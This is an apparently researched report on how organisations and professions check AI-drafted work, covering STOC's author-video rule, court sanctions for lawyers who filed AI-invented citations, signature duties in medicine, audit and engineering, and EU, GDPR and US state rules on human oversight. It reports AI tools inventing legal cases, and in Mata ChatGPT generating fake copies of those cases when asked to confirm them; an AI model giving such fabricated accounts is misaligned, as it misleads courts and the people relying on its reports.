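
The Xena post also describes an expert refusing to make claims about a proof before compiling it. Anthropic had asked the expert, who wrote the post, to look at a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but the expert's computer ran out of memory. The expert explained this refusal to Anthropic, which provided a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory.

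Knowing that a theorem is true is different from understanding why. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the Riemann proof with the help of three AI systems. The second version was 265 pages long and still relied on 13 intermediate results that it did not prove. These gaps do not cast doubt on the theorem, because Lean's checkers had already accepted the whole proof, but much work remained before mathematicians could follow the argument.

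### Asking authors to explain their work

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, has tried to ensure that authors understand what they submit. Its programme committee writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them, and it worries about speakers who cannot answer basic questions about their own results.

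STOC 2027 requires all listed authors to be human, give their names and take full responsibility for the paper. Nobody may submit more than five papers. Authors may use AI but must disclose any substantial use. They must also submit a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one of them appears and explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties. AI may help with the slides, but an author has to give the talk. STOC treats a paper without a video as withdrawn.

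The video is a stronger test than a signature, because it is hard to explain a proof for 20 minutes without having studied it. But reviewers do not have to watch it. The conference's public list shows 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. At 25 minutes each, the videos would total nearly 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the 99 committee members. Only one author has to speak, though all of them are responsible. A recording also can't show whether the speaker could answer an unexpected question.

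The rule could also penalise people who understand their work but present it badly, because reviewers may reject a paper solely for a poor talk. In Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow expects the videos to discourage people from generating papers with a few prompts, but worries that they will disadvantage authors who aren't native English speakers and worsen unconscious bias. The committee calls the rules experiments and will not announce its decisions until February 2027, so there is no evidence yet that the rules work.

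An employer could adapt the idea by asking reviewers to explain a few of their recent approvals to a colleague, whose questions would make it harder to rely on a prepared script.

### Which work can become a matter of checking rules?

Organisations can let a computer apply rules when the rules are explicit, the facts are in reliable records and few cases need an exception. Refund deadlines and length-of-service conditions often meet these conditions, as does another of AWS's examples, a rule that loans above 500,000 need a co-signer. Experts then review the rules instead of applying them to each case. They should spend far longer on a rule than they would have spent on a single case, because a faulty rule can affect thousands of people, as Ofqual's grading algorithm did. They also need to review the rule again whenever the policy changes.

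This does not work when the expert's main task is to establish the facts. A solver could apply a rule about what to do when a mammogram shows a suspicious mass, but a radiologist first has to decide whether the image shows one.

Standards such as "reasonable" or "medically necessary" are also difficult to formalise. An organisation can replace them with numbers, but that may change what they mean. The health insurer in the earlier examples could define the improvement it requires for extra physiotherapy as a 10% gain on a mobility score, which a computer could easily verify. But the rule would be wrong for patients with progressive diseases, and the standards writer would still have to decide on an exception.

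Much professional work combines rules with judgment. In the insurer's drug case, a solver could prove that the policy requires a denial if the patient has not tried the cheaper drug. But if the AI system missed the letter showing that the patient had tried it, the wrongful denial would still pass the solver's check. A doctor could stop rechecking the logic and spend the time looking for such letters.

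The time saved by formal verification depends on how much of a review consists of applying rules. For the employer whose AI system drafts 300 letters a day, each needing a 12-minute check, reviews take 60 hours a day. If four of the 12 minutes go on applying rules, formal verification would save 20 of those hours. Checking the facts would take the other 40, or nearly seven hours each for six people.

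## Who answers for work that a professional has signed?

Lawyers who sign a court filing are responsible for its contents, even if another person or an AI wrote it. Court filings are the clearest example of responsibility for signed work, because written rules define what the signature means and judges publish their decisions about lawyers who break those rules. Doctors, auditors and engineers make somewhat different promises when they sign.

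### What does a lawyer certify by signing?

In US federal trial courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every written filing for a client in a civil case. A lawyer who presents a filing to the court certifies that:

- it has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay;
- its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing the law;
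- its factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will after further investigation;
- its denials of the other side's claims have a similar basis.

The lawyer certifies this to the best of their knowledge, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". A lawyer who reads a case and draws a debatable conclusion from it has made an inquiry, but one who cites a case without looking it up has not, even if they sincerely believe it exists.

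New York's state courts have a similar rule. A lawyer who signs a paper certifies that it contains no frivolous legal argument and no false statement of an important fact. In December 2025, a committee advising the state's courts considered whether invented citations called for a new rule and decided that the existing rules were enough, according to *Cassata v Michael Macrina Architect, P.C.* (Kevins, 2026), a New York decision on a filing with invented cases.

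Neither rule depends on who wrote the text. Lawyers have long signed briefs that junior colleagues drafted. Kevins quotes a 2018 opinion on plagiarism from the New York City Bar Association, which described a signature as "a commitment to take responsibility for the contentions in the brief", not a claim to have written it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied the same reasoning to AI in *LNU v. Blanche* (2026). It held that lawyers break the rules when they sign and file a false citation, and that it generally doesn't matter whether a machine or a person made the mistake.

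### How common are invented citations?

The first widely reported case was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions, records that the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six cases that did not exist. When the other side and the court questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies, which ChatGPT had also generated. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He also made the lawyers write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

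By 23 November 2026 the researcher Damien Charlotin had found 2,334 cases worldwide, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Most involve people representing themselves. The best available breakdown covers only the United States and comes from Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data and counted the entries in Charlotin's database on 12 October:

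| Who relied on the invented material | US cases |
|---|---|
| People representing themselves | 885 |
| Lawyers | 587 |
| Others, such as expert witnesses and judges | about 20 |
| All | 1,492 |

The number of US cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. But the quarterly number of cases worldwide, counting all parties, fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes most of the fall to better AI models and tools, and does not think hallucinations are a major problem for the courts. The latest figures may rise as he finds more decisions.

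The database is a poor guide to how often lawyers make these mistakes, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many invented citations went unnoticed. Some entries record only a warning, and Vaquill found a professional sanction in just 116 of the 587 US cases involving lawyers. Where the database gave a sum of money, the median was $3,000.

The Eastern District of Oklahoma's *Candor, Accuracy, and Responsibility in Court Filings* (2026) states that Rule 11 also applies to people without a lawyer. Judges often only warn them, though a Missouri court ordered one to pay $10,000. Lawyers have less excuse, since their training and licence are the reason a court relies on their signature.

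### Cassata v. Macrina

The New York case began with a beach house on Long Island whose wooden frame collapsed during building work in January 2023. The owners sued the architect, whose lawyers raised 36 defences. The owners asked the court to strike them out. An associate at the architect's law firm, Milber Makris Plousadis & Seiden, filed a response on 17 November 2025, 14 months after she joined the bar.

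The associate's filing cited two cases that did not exist and quoted from one of them. It also cited two real cases for points they did not support. She had copied large parts of it from a brief in an unrelated case, whose author had already been in trouble with a judge for citing non-existent cases. She could have found this out by reading the decision in that case.

She and her supervising lawyer admitted all this at a hearing in December, but she denied using AI. She said she had found the brief on Westlaw, a legal research service, and pasted it in without checking it. Kevins thought it more likely that AI had helped her find it. The evidence for this was fairly thin. The supervisor thought the firm had recently acquired Westlaw's AI version, and the filing fit the case poorly, but copying would explain the poor fit just as well. Whether AI had helped had no bearing on whether the associate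 had broken the rules.

The supervising lawyer told the court that nothing at his "level of review" had suggested plagiarism or improper use of AI. The decision does not describe that review further, but anyone who looked up the two invented cases would not have found them. The lawyer also said that he did not "really know how to use any AI stuff". Kevins concluded that the lawyer could not properly supervise an associate's use of a tool he did not know how to use.

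He failed again after the owners' lawyers complained. He and another senior member of the firm revised the associate's letter to the court, which apologised for "citation inaccuracies" but did not admit that two of the cases were invented.

The firm's handbook had rules on AI. The supervisor said that the associate had broken them if she had used AI, and that the firm had since given its lawyers more training on them. Kevins pointed out that the rules did not cover copying a brief that someone else had written with AI, which is what the associate said she had done. The supervisor accepted that this might be a gap. A rule requiring someone to look up every citation, whatever its source, would have covered both situations.

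Kevins decided on sanctions using three tests from an Oklahoma case, *Mattox*: whether a person checked every cited authority before filing, whether the lawyers promptly admitted and corrected the problem, and whether supervisors and the firm had adequate safeguards. The associate failed the first two tests, and her supervisor and the firm failed the last two.

The associate and the supervisor each had to pay $1,000 to a fund that protects lawyers' clients. The firm had to pay $8,000 towards the owners' legal costs. The fines were punishments, while the $8,000 compensated the other side, so the firm's 80% share of the total doesn't measure its share of the blame. Kevins took the associate's inexperience into account but did not accept it as an excuse. She found no intention to deceive and did not refer anyone for professional discipline.

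Kevins struck out the response and refused to let the firm submit a new one, so the architect also bore some of the consequences, despite having done nothing wrong in the filing.

### A large firm's safeguards fail

Better safeguards might have prevented the mistakes in *Cassata*, but they did not prevent similar ones at Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious US law firms. On 18 April 2026 a partner wrote to the chief bankruptcy judge in Manhattan to apologise for a motion containing AI hallucinations. The ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI* reports that the firm attached a three-page list of about three dozen errors. Some were invented passages attributed to real cases, and others were clerical errors that the firm said were unrelated to AI. Lawyers from an opposing firm had found the problem.

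Sullivan & Cromwell had made AI training compulsory, tracked who completed it and told its lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything". It also had a second review, which failed to catch the errors.

The trials with doctors in Lahore suggest that records of completed training are weak evidence of careful checking. A firm will also find it hard to enforce a rule to "verify everything" unless it records who opened each case and which passage they compared with the brief. A second reviewer who assumes the first has made these comparisons may check only the argument and the style. The opposing lawyers had a stronger reason to check the cases, since they would gain from finding a mistake.

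### Lawyers who sign without checking

Courts have had to rule on lawyers who signed a colleague's work without examining it. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, decided in Wyoming in February 2025, a lawyer used his firm's AI system and filed a document that cited eight non-existent cases. Two other lawyers shared responsibility for the filing. Kevins quotes the court's view that making no inquiry is never reasonable, even when the signer relies on an experienced colleague. The court compared such a lawyer to someone who signs a contract without reading it and is still bound by its terms.

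The Wyoming court fined the drafter $3,000 and withdrew his permission to appear in the case. It fined the lawyer who had signed and the one who had sponsored him $1,000 each. The court gave the lawyers credit for promptly withdrawing the filing, admitting they had used AI and paying the other side's costs.

The Ninth Circuit went further in *LNU v. Blanche*, an asylum case. At the law firm involved, law graduates who were not yet licensed wrote the legal arguments in briefs. The two lawyers responsible for the case told the court that they "do not normally vet citations" when reviewing briefs, which the judges called "an extraordinary confession". One of them had signed a brief that cited two invented cases and misquoted two real ones. He said he had not known his staff were using AI, which the firm prohibited, and that they were supposed to check their own citations. The court accepted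 neither excuse, because by signing the brief he had stated that he had personally reviewed it and the authorities it cited.

The court said that a competent lawyer must confirm that each case exists and is roughly on the right subject, and "must also read and reason". The judges distinguished fabrications, such as an invented case, from inaccuracies, such as a real case that does not support the argument. They thought inaccuracies might do more damage in the long run, because a reviewer usually has to read the source closely to notice one.

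The order itself contains a small example of such a mistake. It cites a test of AI research tools built for lawyers and reports that Westlaw's tool hallucinated in 17% of answers and Lexis's in 33%. The test found 33% for Westlaw and 17% for Lexis, as the New York decision correctly reports. Checking that the study exists would not have caught the mistake, because the study is real and contains both numbers.

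The lawyers made their position worse after filing the brief. They asked to replace the invented case "Eduardo v. Garland" with a real one, *Udo v. Garland*, and called the original a typographical error. But *Udo* did not support the main point either. One of them told the judges three times that nobody had used AI, then conceded a few minutes later that it was possible. The court suspended both from practising before it for six months and ordered each to pay $2,500. For two years, every lawyer at the firm must also state under penalty of perjury whether AI was used in a filing and that the signer has personally reviewed it. The judges said an honest explanation and an apology at the start might have led to a lighter penalty.

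Correcting a brief also requires reading the sources. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how a lawyer in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware Court of Chancery case, removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but left the false statements of law in place. The judge fined him $2,500 but did not penalise his firm, according to *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (Bureau of AI, 2026). In federal courts, by contrast, Rule 11 normally makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations.

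In California, lawyers cannot satisfy their duty to check a brief by delegating the check to an assistant. Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026) reproduces a decision about a lawyer who used AI to add material to a brief during breaks in another trial. He asked his paralegal to verify the additions, but she thought he had already done so. The appeal court ordered him to pay $1,500 and said that his plan would have been inadequate even without the misunderstanding, because a lawyer had to review the cases. It also thought the quotations should have made him suspicious, because they stated exactly what he wanted to prove and he had not found them when he researched the same question earlier.

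### What happens to local counsel?

A lawyer from another state usually has to work with a locally licensed lawyer to take part in a case. These local counsel may have little to do with the drafting, but their names appear on the filings. In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware considered the conduct of three lawyers whose brief cited authorities that AI had invented. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge found all three had broken the rules of professional conduct, but imposed $3,000 sanctions only on the two who were not local counsel. Local counsel said that he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors.

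Other courts have been stricter. In Oregon, local counsel had to pay about $14,200 (15% of $94,704 in costs and fees) for failing to take a meaningful part in a case where a visiting lawyer filed more than 20 false citations and quotations, according to Mealey's *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026). In Mississippi, where both sides in a dispute over legal fees had filed invented citations, the judge removed all four lawyers from the case, including two local counsel who had not written the filings. The law firm Steptoe reports that the judge also barred the two visiting lawyers from the district for two years.

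In a case with six lawyers on the record, a federal judge in Kansas released one from further sanctions and penalised the rest in proportion to their roles (District of Kansas, 2026).

| Case | Lawyer who drafted the filing | Others responsible |
|---|---|---|
| *Wadsworth*, Wyoming, 2025 | $3,000 and removal from the case | $1,000 each for the signer and the sponsor |
| *Mattox*, Oklahoma, 2025 | $3,000 | $2,000 for a lawyer who neither drafted nor signed; $1,000 for the managing partner |
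| *Cassata*, New York, 2026 | $1,000 | $1,000 for the supervisor; $8,000 in costs for the firm |
| *LNU*, Ninth Circuit, 2026 | No penalty for the unlicensed writers | $2,500 and six months' suspension each for the signer and the lawyer who argued the case |

The drafter often receives the heaviest penalty, but a lawyer who signs someone else's work can't rely on that. In *LNU*, the people who wrote the brief were not licensed and had not signed it, so the lawyers above them bore the whole penalty. Whether this division of blame is fair is a separate question from what the rules require.

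### Should lawyers answer for the other side's mistakes?

Some judges now also criticise lawyers who fail to notice invented cases in their opponents' filings. The ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* describes a California appeal in which the court fined one lawyer $10,000 for invented citations. The court then refused to award legal fees to the other side, whose lawyers had not alerted it and seemed to have learned of the problem from the judges. In Minnesota, a judge found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked his opponent's citations, but did not sanction the lawyer because he had cited no invented cases himself.

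Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, calls it "somewhat of a slippery slope" to sanction lawyers whose own submissions are accurate. These lawyers have not signed their opponent's faulty filing or told the court anything false. Punishing them would separate the duty to check a filing from the act of signing it, and would shift the work of checking onto the victims of a careless filing. The burden could be heavy for lawyers who often face people representing themselves, who account for most of the known cases.

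April Dawson, a law professor who has followed these decisions, replies that reading the other side's cases is part of representing a client. A lawyer who reads them will find out if a case does not exist. That is a good argument for a duty to the client, and it may justify refusing to pay a lawyer for bad work, but it is a weaker argument for fining someone who has not misled the court.

The objection does not help lawyers who repeat an opponent's invented case. In a California dispute over custody of a dog, one lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. The other side's lawyer then included them in a draft order that she submitted to the judge, who adopted it. Her client appealed on the ground that the order relied on fake cases, but the appeal court held that he had lost the right to complain because his own lawyer had given those cases to the judge without checking them.

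### Doctors, auditors and engineers

In American medicine, a signature mainly identifies who is responsible for a service or an order. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, requires hospitals to have the person who provided or evaluated a service authenticate each entry about it in the patient's record. Under federal drug rules, a secretary may write out a prescription for a controlled drug, but the doctor who signs it must make the medical decision and is responsible if the prescription does not comply with the law.

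When a trainee interprets a scan, Medicare pays the senior doctor only if they record that they personally reviewed the image and the interpretation. Countersigning alone is not enough. This billing rule covers trainees, not AI, but a hospital could apply the same test to senior radiologists who sign AI drafts. In a malpractice case, the main question would be whether the doctor's care met the profession's standard. The signature helps to show who gave that care, but does not prove that it met the standard.

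An audit partner takes responsibility for a team's work without having to repeat it. In audits of US listed companies, the firm signs the report and names the partner in a separate public form. In the UK, the partner signs in their own name on the firm's behalf, though under the Companies Act 2006 this creates no additional civil liability. The report gives "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement, which is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. US standards make the partner responsible for the audit and for proper supervision, and a reviewer outside the team also has to approve the report before the firm issues it. The standards let other team members do much of the testing and some of the supervising, whereas a lawyer who signs a brief in the Ninth Circuit has to read every case it cites.

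Engineers have less freedom to approve work that others have finished. The model law for licensing engineers in American states requires the engineer responsible for a project to have "direct control and personal supervision" of the work. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics forbids members to sign plans that were not prepared under their direction and control. An engineer who receives a finished bridge design from an AI system therefore generally can't make it acceptable just by reading it carefully and sealing it. The engineer has to control how the design develops, including its assumptions and the choice between alternatives.

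Florida's rules include a test of this control. An engineer who signs a document must be able to answer questions about the decisions in it, in enough detail to show that they made those decisions and understood the project. This resembles the computer science conference's video rule, except that a licensing board can ask unexpected questions.

### Which duties can the signer delegate?

Most of these rules predate generative AI and refer to human assistants. Courts have already applied the lawyers' rules to AI. The table's entries for the other professions are based on the assumption that an AI system may do no more than a human assistant could.

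| Signer | Work that others may do | Duty that stays with the signer |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | Research, drafting and a first check of citations | Reading the cited authorities and judging whether they support the argument |
| Doctor | Preparing notes, reports and prescriptions | Making the medical judgment, and examining the evidence it depends on |
| Audit partner | Testing the accounts and supervising parts of the work | Responsibility for the whole audit and for adequate supervision |
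| Engineer | Calculations and drawings under the engineer's direction | Controlling the work and making or approving its important decisions |

The lawyers' row is based on the California and Ninth Circuit decisions, which are among the strictest. Elsewhere, a lawyer might be able to show that relying on a colleague for part of the check was reasonable, provided that the colleague did a real check. In one opinion, the American Bar Association accepts that the amount of verification needed depends on the AI tool and the task. Even so, a firm that hires a second lawyer to read its briefs, as the firm in *LNU* has done, should not assume that the lawyer who signs them no longer has to read them.

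A second AI system cannot take over the duty either. It can compare citations with a legal database and flag any that are missing, which leaves the lawyer more time for the cases that exist. But the lawyers in *Mata* asked ChatGPT to confirm the cases it had invented, and the court still held them responsible for the result.

Reading time limits how many AI-written briefs a lawyer can responsibly sign, just as it limits what other reviewers can sign. If a brief cites 30 cases and each takes ten minutes to read, the lawyer needs five hours to read them all, even if the AI system wrote the brief in five minutes.

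## What does the law require of organisations that rely on human reviewers?

Laws on human review mostly require organisations to choose capable reviewers and give them the power to reject the AI's decisions. None of the main EU, US or UK rules on AI sets a minimum share of mistakes that reviewers must catch, or explicitly requires employers to test whether reviewers notice mistakes. The EU's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed rules, but those about reviewers will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

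### Which AI systems do the EU rules cover?

The AI Act's rules on reviewers cover two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first is systems used for purposes listed in the Act, such as selecting job applicants, grading students and deciding who receives public benefits. The second is AI in products, including many medical devices, that need an independent safety check under other EU laws.

A system that drafts chest X-ray reports would normally belong to the second group. A private health insurer's claims system is harder to classify, because the list covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but doesn't mention claims decisions.

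Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a high-risk AI system stays in that class even if an organisation adds a human reviewer (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high risk AI system?*, 2026). Otherwise, the duty to appoint a reviewer for high-risk systems would no longer apply once an organisation had appointed one.

### What must the developer do?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Developers can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both (European Commission, *Article 14*, consolidated text). The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it.

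The developer must also supply the system in a form that lets reviewers do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The examples below concern a recruiter who uses an AI system to score recorded job interviews.

| What the reviewer must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | The recruiter knows that poor audio makes scores less reliable |
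| Remain aware of automation bias | The recruiter knows that people tend to accept scores too readily |
| Interpret the output correctly | The recruiter knows whether a score of 70 is a percentage or a rank |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The recruiter interviews someone the system scored poorly |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | The recruiter halts the scoring when the system mixes up two applicants |

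Article 14 names automation bias, particularly in systems that give people recommendations for their decisions, but requires only that reviewers be able to stay aware of it. Awareness is a weak defence. In the Berlin experiments, 80% of the students who had received only a warning still missed the first fault that the automated aid failed to report.

### What must the deployer do?

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Polish job-centre managers who discouraged staff from changing the algorithm's categories would probably have broken this rule, because their staff lacked real authority.

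Article 26 does not mention time. A reviewer with 15 seconds to check each exam answer could argue that their employer has not given them the necessary support, but no court can rule on this until the duty applies.

The deployer must also follow the developer's instructions and monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to people's health, safety or rights, it must inform the developer and the authorities and suspend use. Employers must tell workers before subjecting them to a high-risk system. For the listed uses, deployers must also tell people when a system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

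This division of duties can leave a gap. The developer might specify that a qualified person should check every interview score, and the deployer might give one recruiter 2,000 scores a day. Each could claim to have followed the article that applies to it, although a regulator might decide that the recruiter lacked support. A deployer that breaks Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

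The AI Act mostly requires paperwork as evidence of oversight. Developers must describe their oversight measures in the technical documentation and the instructions for use. Deployers must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. These logs could record a recruiter's approval of an interview score without recording whether the recruiter had watched the interview.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that a requirement for effective oversight is hard to check with traditional compliance tests. An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it, but it is much harder to establish that reviewers understand a system's limits or remain aware of automation bias hours into a shift. The problem isn't confined to Europe, as the paper notes that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already have similar but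 less specific requirements for human involvement.

### Why does facial recognition need two reviewers?

The AI Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, the recognition of people at a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a face scan that unlocks an office door.

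Suppose a stadium uses cameras to look for people banned for violence, and the system wrongly matches a visitor to someone on the list. If two reviewers each confirm 20% of false matches and judge independently, both will confirm 4% of them. But if the second reviewer always follows the first, the stadium will still act on 20%. The word "separately" therefore matters, and two signatures on a form would not prove that two people had compared the faces.

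For these systems, the AI Act also requires logs that identify the people who verified each result. An inspector can use them to see who approved a false match and whether two reviewers who work as a pair always agree.

The two-person rule has a wide exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these settings could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception may remove the second reviewer where a mistake would do the most harm.

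### What did the Digital Omnibus change?

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the AI Act, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of those duties were due to start, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The dates below come from the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

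| Duty | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 14 and 26 for the listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| AI literacy (Article 4) | 2 February 2025 | Already applies, in a weaker form since 27 July 2026 |

If a system was on the market or in service before the relevant date, the high-risk duties apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer could therefore keep using an interview-scoring system from 2027 without having to meet the duties in Article 26. Developers often replace their models, so whether the duties apply will depend largely on whether a new model counts as a significant design change.

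The Omnibus may also reduce what developers of medical AI have to do. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where certain product laws, including the one on medical devices, already protect people at least as well as the AI Act. It can then limit the AI Act's requirements for those products, including those in Article 14, as long as overall protection does not fall. It cannot limit Article 26, so hospitals would still have to assign capable reviewers.

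Article 4 of the EU AI Act contains the only duty that already covers reviewers of every AI system, high-risk or not. It originally required developers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". They must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. An employer that runs a sensible course can therefore comply even if some reviewers learn little from it.

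### How much training is enough?

The AI Act sets no minimum training hours or pass mark for human reviewers. EU airport security rules are much stricter, since they require extra training for officers who spot too few of the fake threats inserted into their X-ray images.

In 2025, before the Omnibus weakened Article 4, the European Commission told employers in *AI Literacy* that asking staff to read a system's instructions might well be insufficient. It also wrote that a "human-in-the-loop" needs skills suited to the particular system. Employers could simply keep an internal record of training, and did not have to measure what their staff knew or obtain certificates.

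National regulators have filled in some details. In *AI literacy*, Germany's Bundesnetzagentur recommends that organisations record the content and length of training and who took part, evaluate the training regularly, and repeat it when systems change. The training it outlines starts with the basics of AI and ends with training for particular roles. The regulator also warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of an organisation's duty of care, especially if it leads to harm, which gives employers a reason to exceed the minimum.

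AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, published its *Human oversight guideline* (2025) as interim advice until European standards are ready. DIN, the German standards body, published a draft of the relevant standard, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The draft's contents list includes testing for automation bias, training material for reviewers, overloaded reviewers and cases where nobody could intervene in real time. It has a separate heading for reviewers' competence only in the part on remote biometric identification, which also covers ways to keep reviewers independent.

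Once the EU has formally recognised such a standard, authorities will presume that a developer who follows it meets the requirements it covers. That presumption can apply to the requirements of Article 14, but not to a deployer's duties under Article 26. A hospital could buy a system that meets the standard and still break the law by assigning an untrained doctor to oversee it.

Deployers may get more help from a draft international standard, listed as ISO/IEC 42105 in DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). The Commission also planned guidelines for 2026 on the duties of developers and deployers, according to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

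### When does a reviewer make a decision human?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a loan or ending their work would usually qualify.

An organisation can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

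Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a decision with real human involvement falls outside it. This gives organisations an incentive to add a reviewer, which European data protection authorities anticipated in guidelines they adopted in 2018. Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies a computer's result without influencing it does not count as human involvement.

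The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA sells lenders scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in outline but called the details a trade secret.

SCHUFA argued that it made no decision, since the lender chose whether to grant the loan. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused almost all consumer loan applications from people with poor scores. The judges also worried that SCHUFA's reading would leave a gap in protection, because the lender might not know how the score worked and the agency that did know would have no duty under Article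 22.

As a result, a developer or supplier can be responsible for an automated decision even when its customer employs a reviewer. The court did not specify how often a lender must depart from the score to avoid drawing strongly on it. A low override rate is ambiguous, since it may mean that the scores are good. Better evidence would be records showing that reviewers considered information the score left out, such as a new job, and sometimes changed the result because of it.

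Courts in Amsterdam have looked more closely at what reviewers did. Uber had closed the accounts of several drivers after its software detected signs of fraud. The company said that a specialist team in Kraków examined such cases, and that two team members had to agree before it closed an account. In 2021 a district court accepted that this was enough human involvement.

The appeal court reversed that finding in April 2023. It considered the human involvement little more than symbolic and noted that Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had. Uber maintained that people had made the decisions, so the disagreement was about evidence. Uber's rule that two people must agree could not make up for the missing evidence.

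The GDPR requires organisations to demonstrate that they comply. The 2018 guidelines advise them to record, in their risk assessment of a system, how far people are involved in a decision and at what stage. After the Uber case, an organisation would also be wise to keep proof of its reviewers' qualifications, the files they opened and the reasons for their decisions. Britain has since written a similar test into law, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement".

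The Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR too, but White & Case reported in summer 2026 that they were still under negotiation.

### Can an insurer deny treatment without a doctor?

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to decide whether treatment is medically necessary. The reviewer must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. AI, algorithms and other software tools may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity.

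In the earlier example of the denied drug, a doctor who read only the AI system's summary before signing would have missed the letter showing that the patient had already tried the cheaper drug. Even though a licensed doctor had signed the denial, a California regulator could object that the doctor had not considered the patient's history.

Other states passed related laws in 2025, with differences that could matter a good deal in practice:

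| State | Main rule |
|---|---|
| Arizona | A medical director must personally review a denial based on medical necessity and use independent judgment |
| Maryland | AI and other software tools may not deny, delay or modify care |
| Nebraska | An AI algorithm may not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity |
| Texas | An automated system may not make a denial, even in part |

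Nebraska's rule is the easiest to satisfy with a signature, since an insurer can argue that the doctor's approval was a second basis for the denial. Arizona's rule is harder to satisfy because it concerns what the doctor does.

In the Cigna denials that ProPublica reported in 2023, the company's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total. Five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours.

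Cigna replied that the system used no AI and that these reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. But patients could still receive a bill. ProPublica also reported that the company expected only about 5% of people to appeal, so appeals would have revealed few of the mistakes.

Neither part of Cigna's reply would necessarily help an insurer under SB 1120. The law covers "other software tools" as well as AI, and California's rules on reviewing medical necessity apply after treatment as well as before it. Patients have also sued Cigna over the system, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of their case to proceed.

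SB 1120 requires insurers to describe their use of AI tools in their written policies, open the tools to inspection and periodically review their performance. It does not set a minimum time per case or require insurers to test their doctors. An inspector could still learn a lot from the time stamps in an insurer's software, as reporters did with Cigna.

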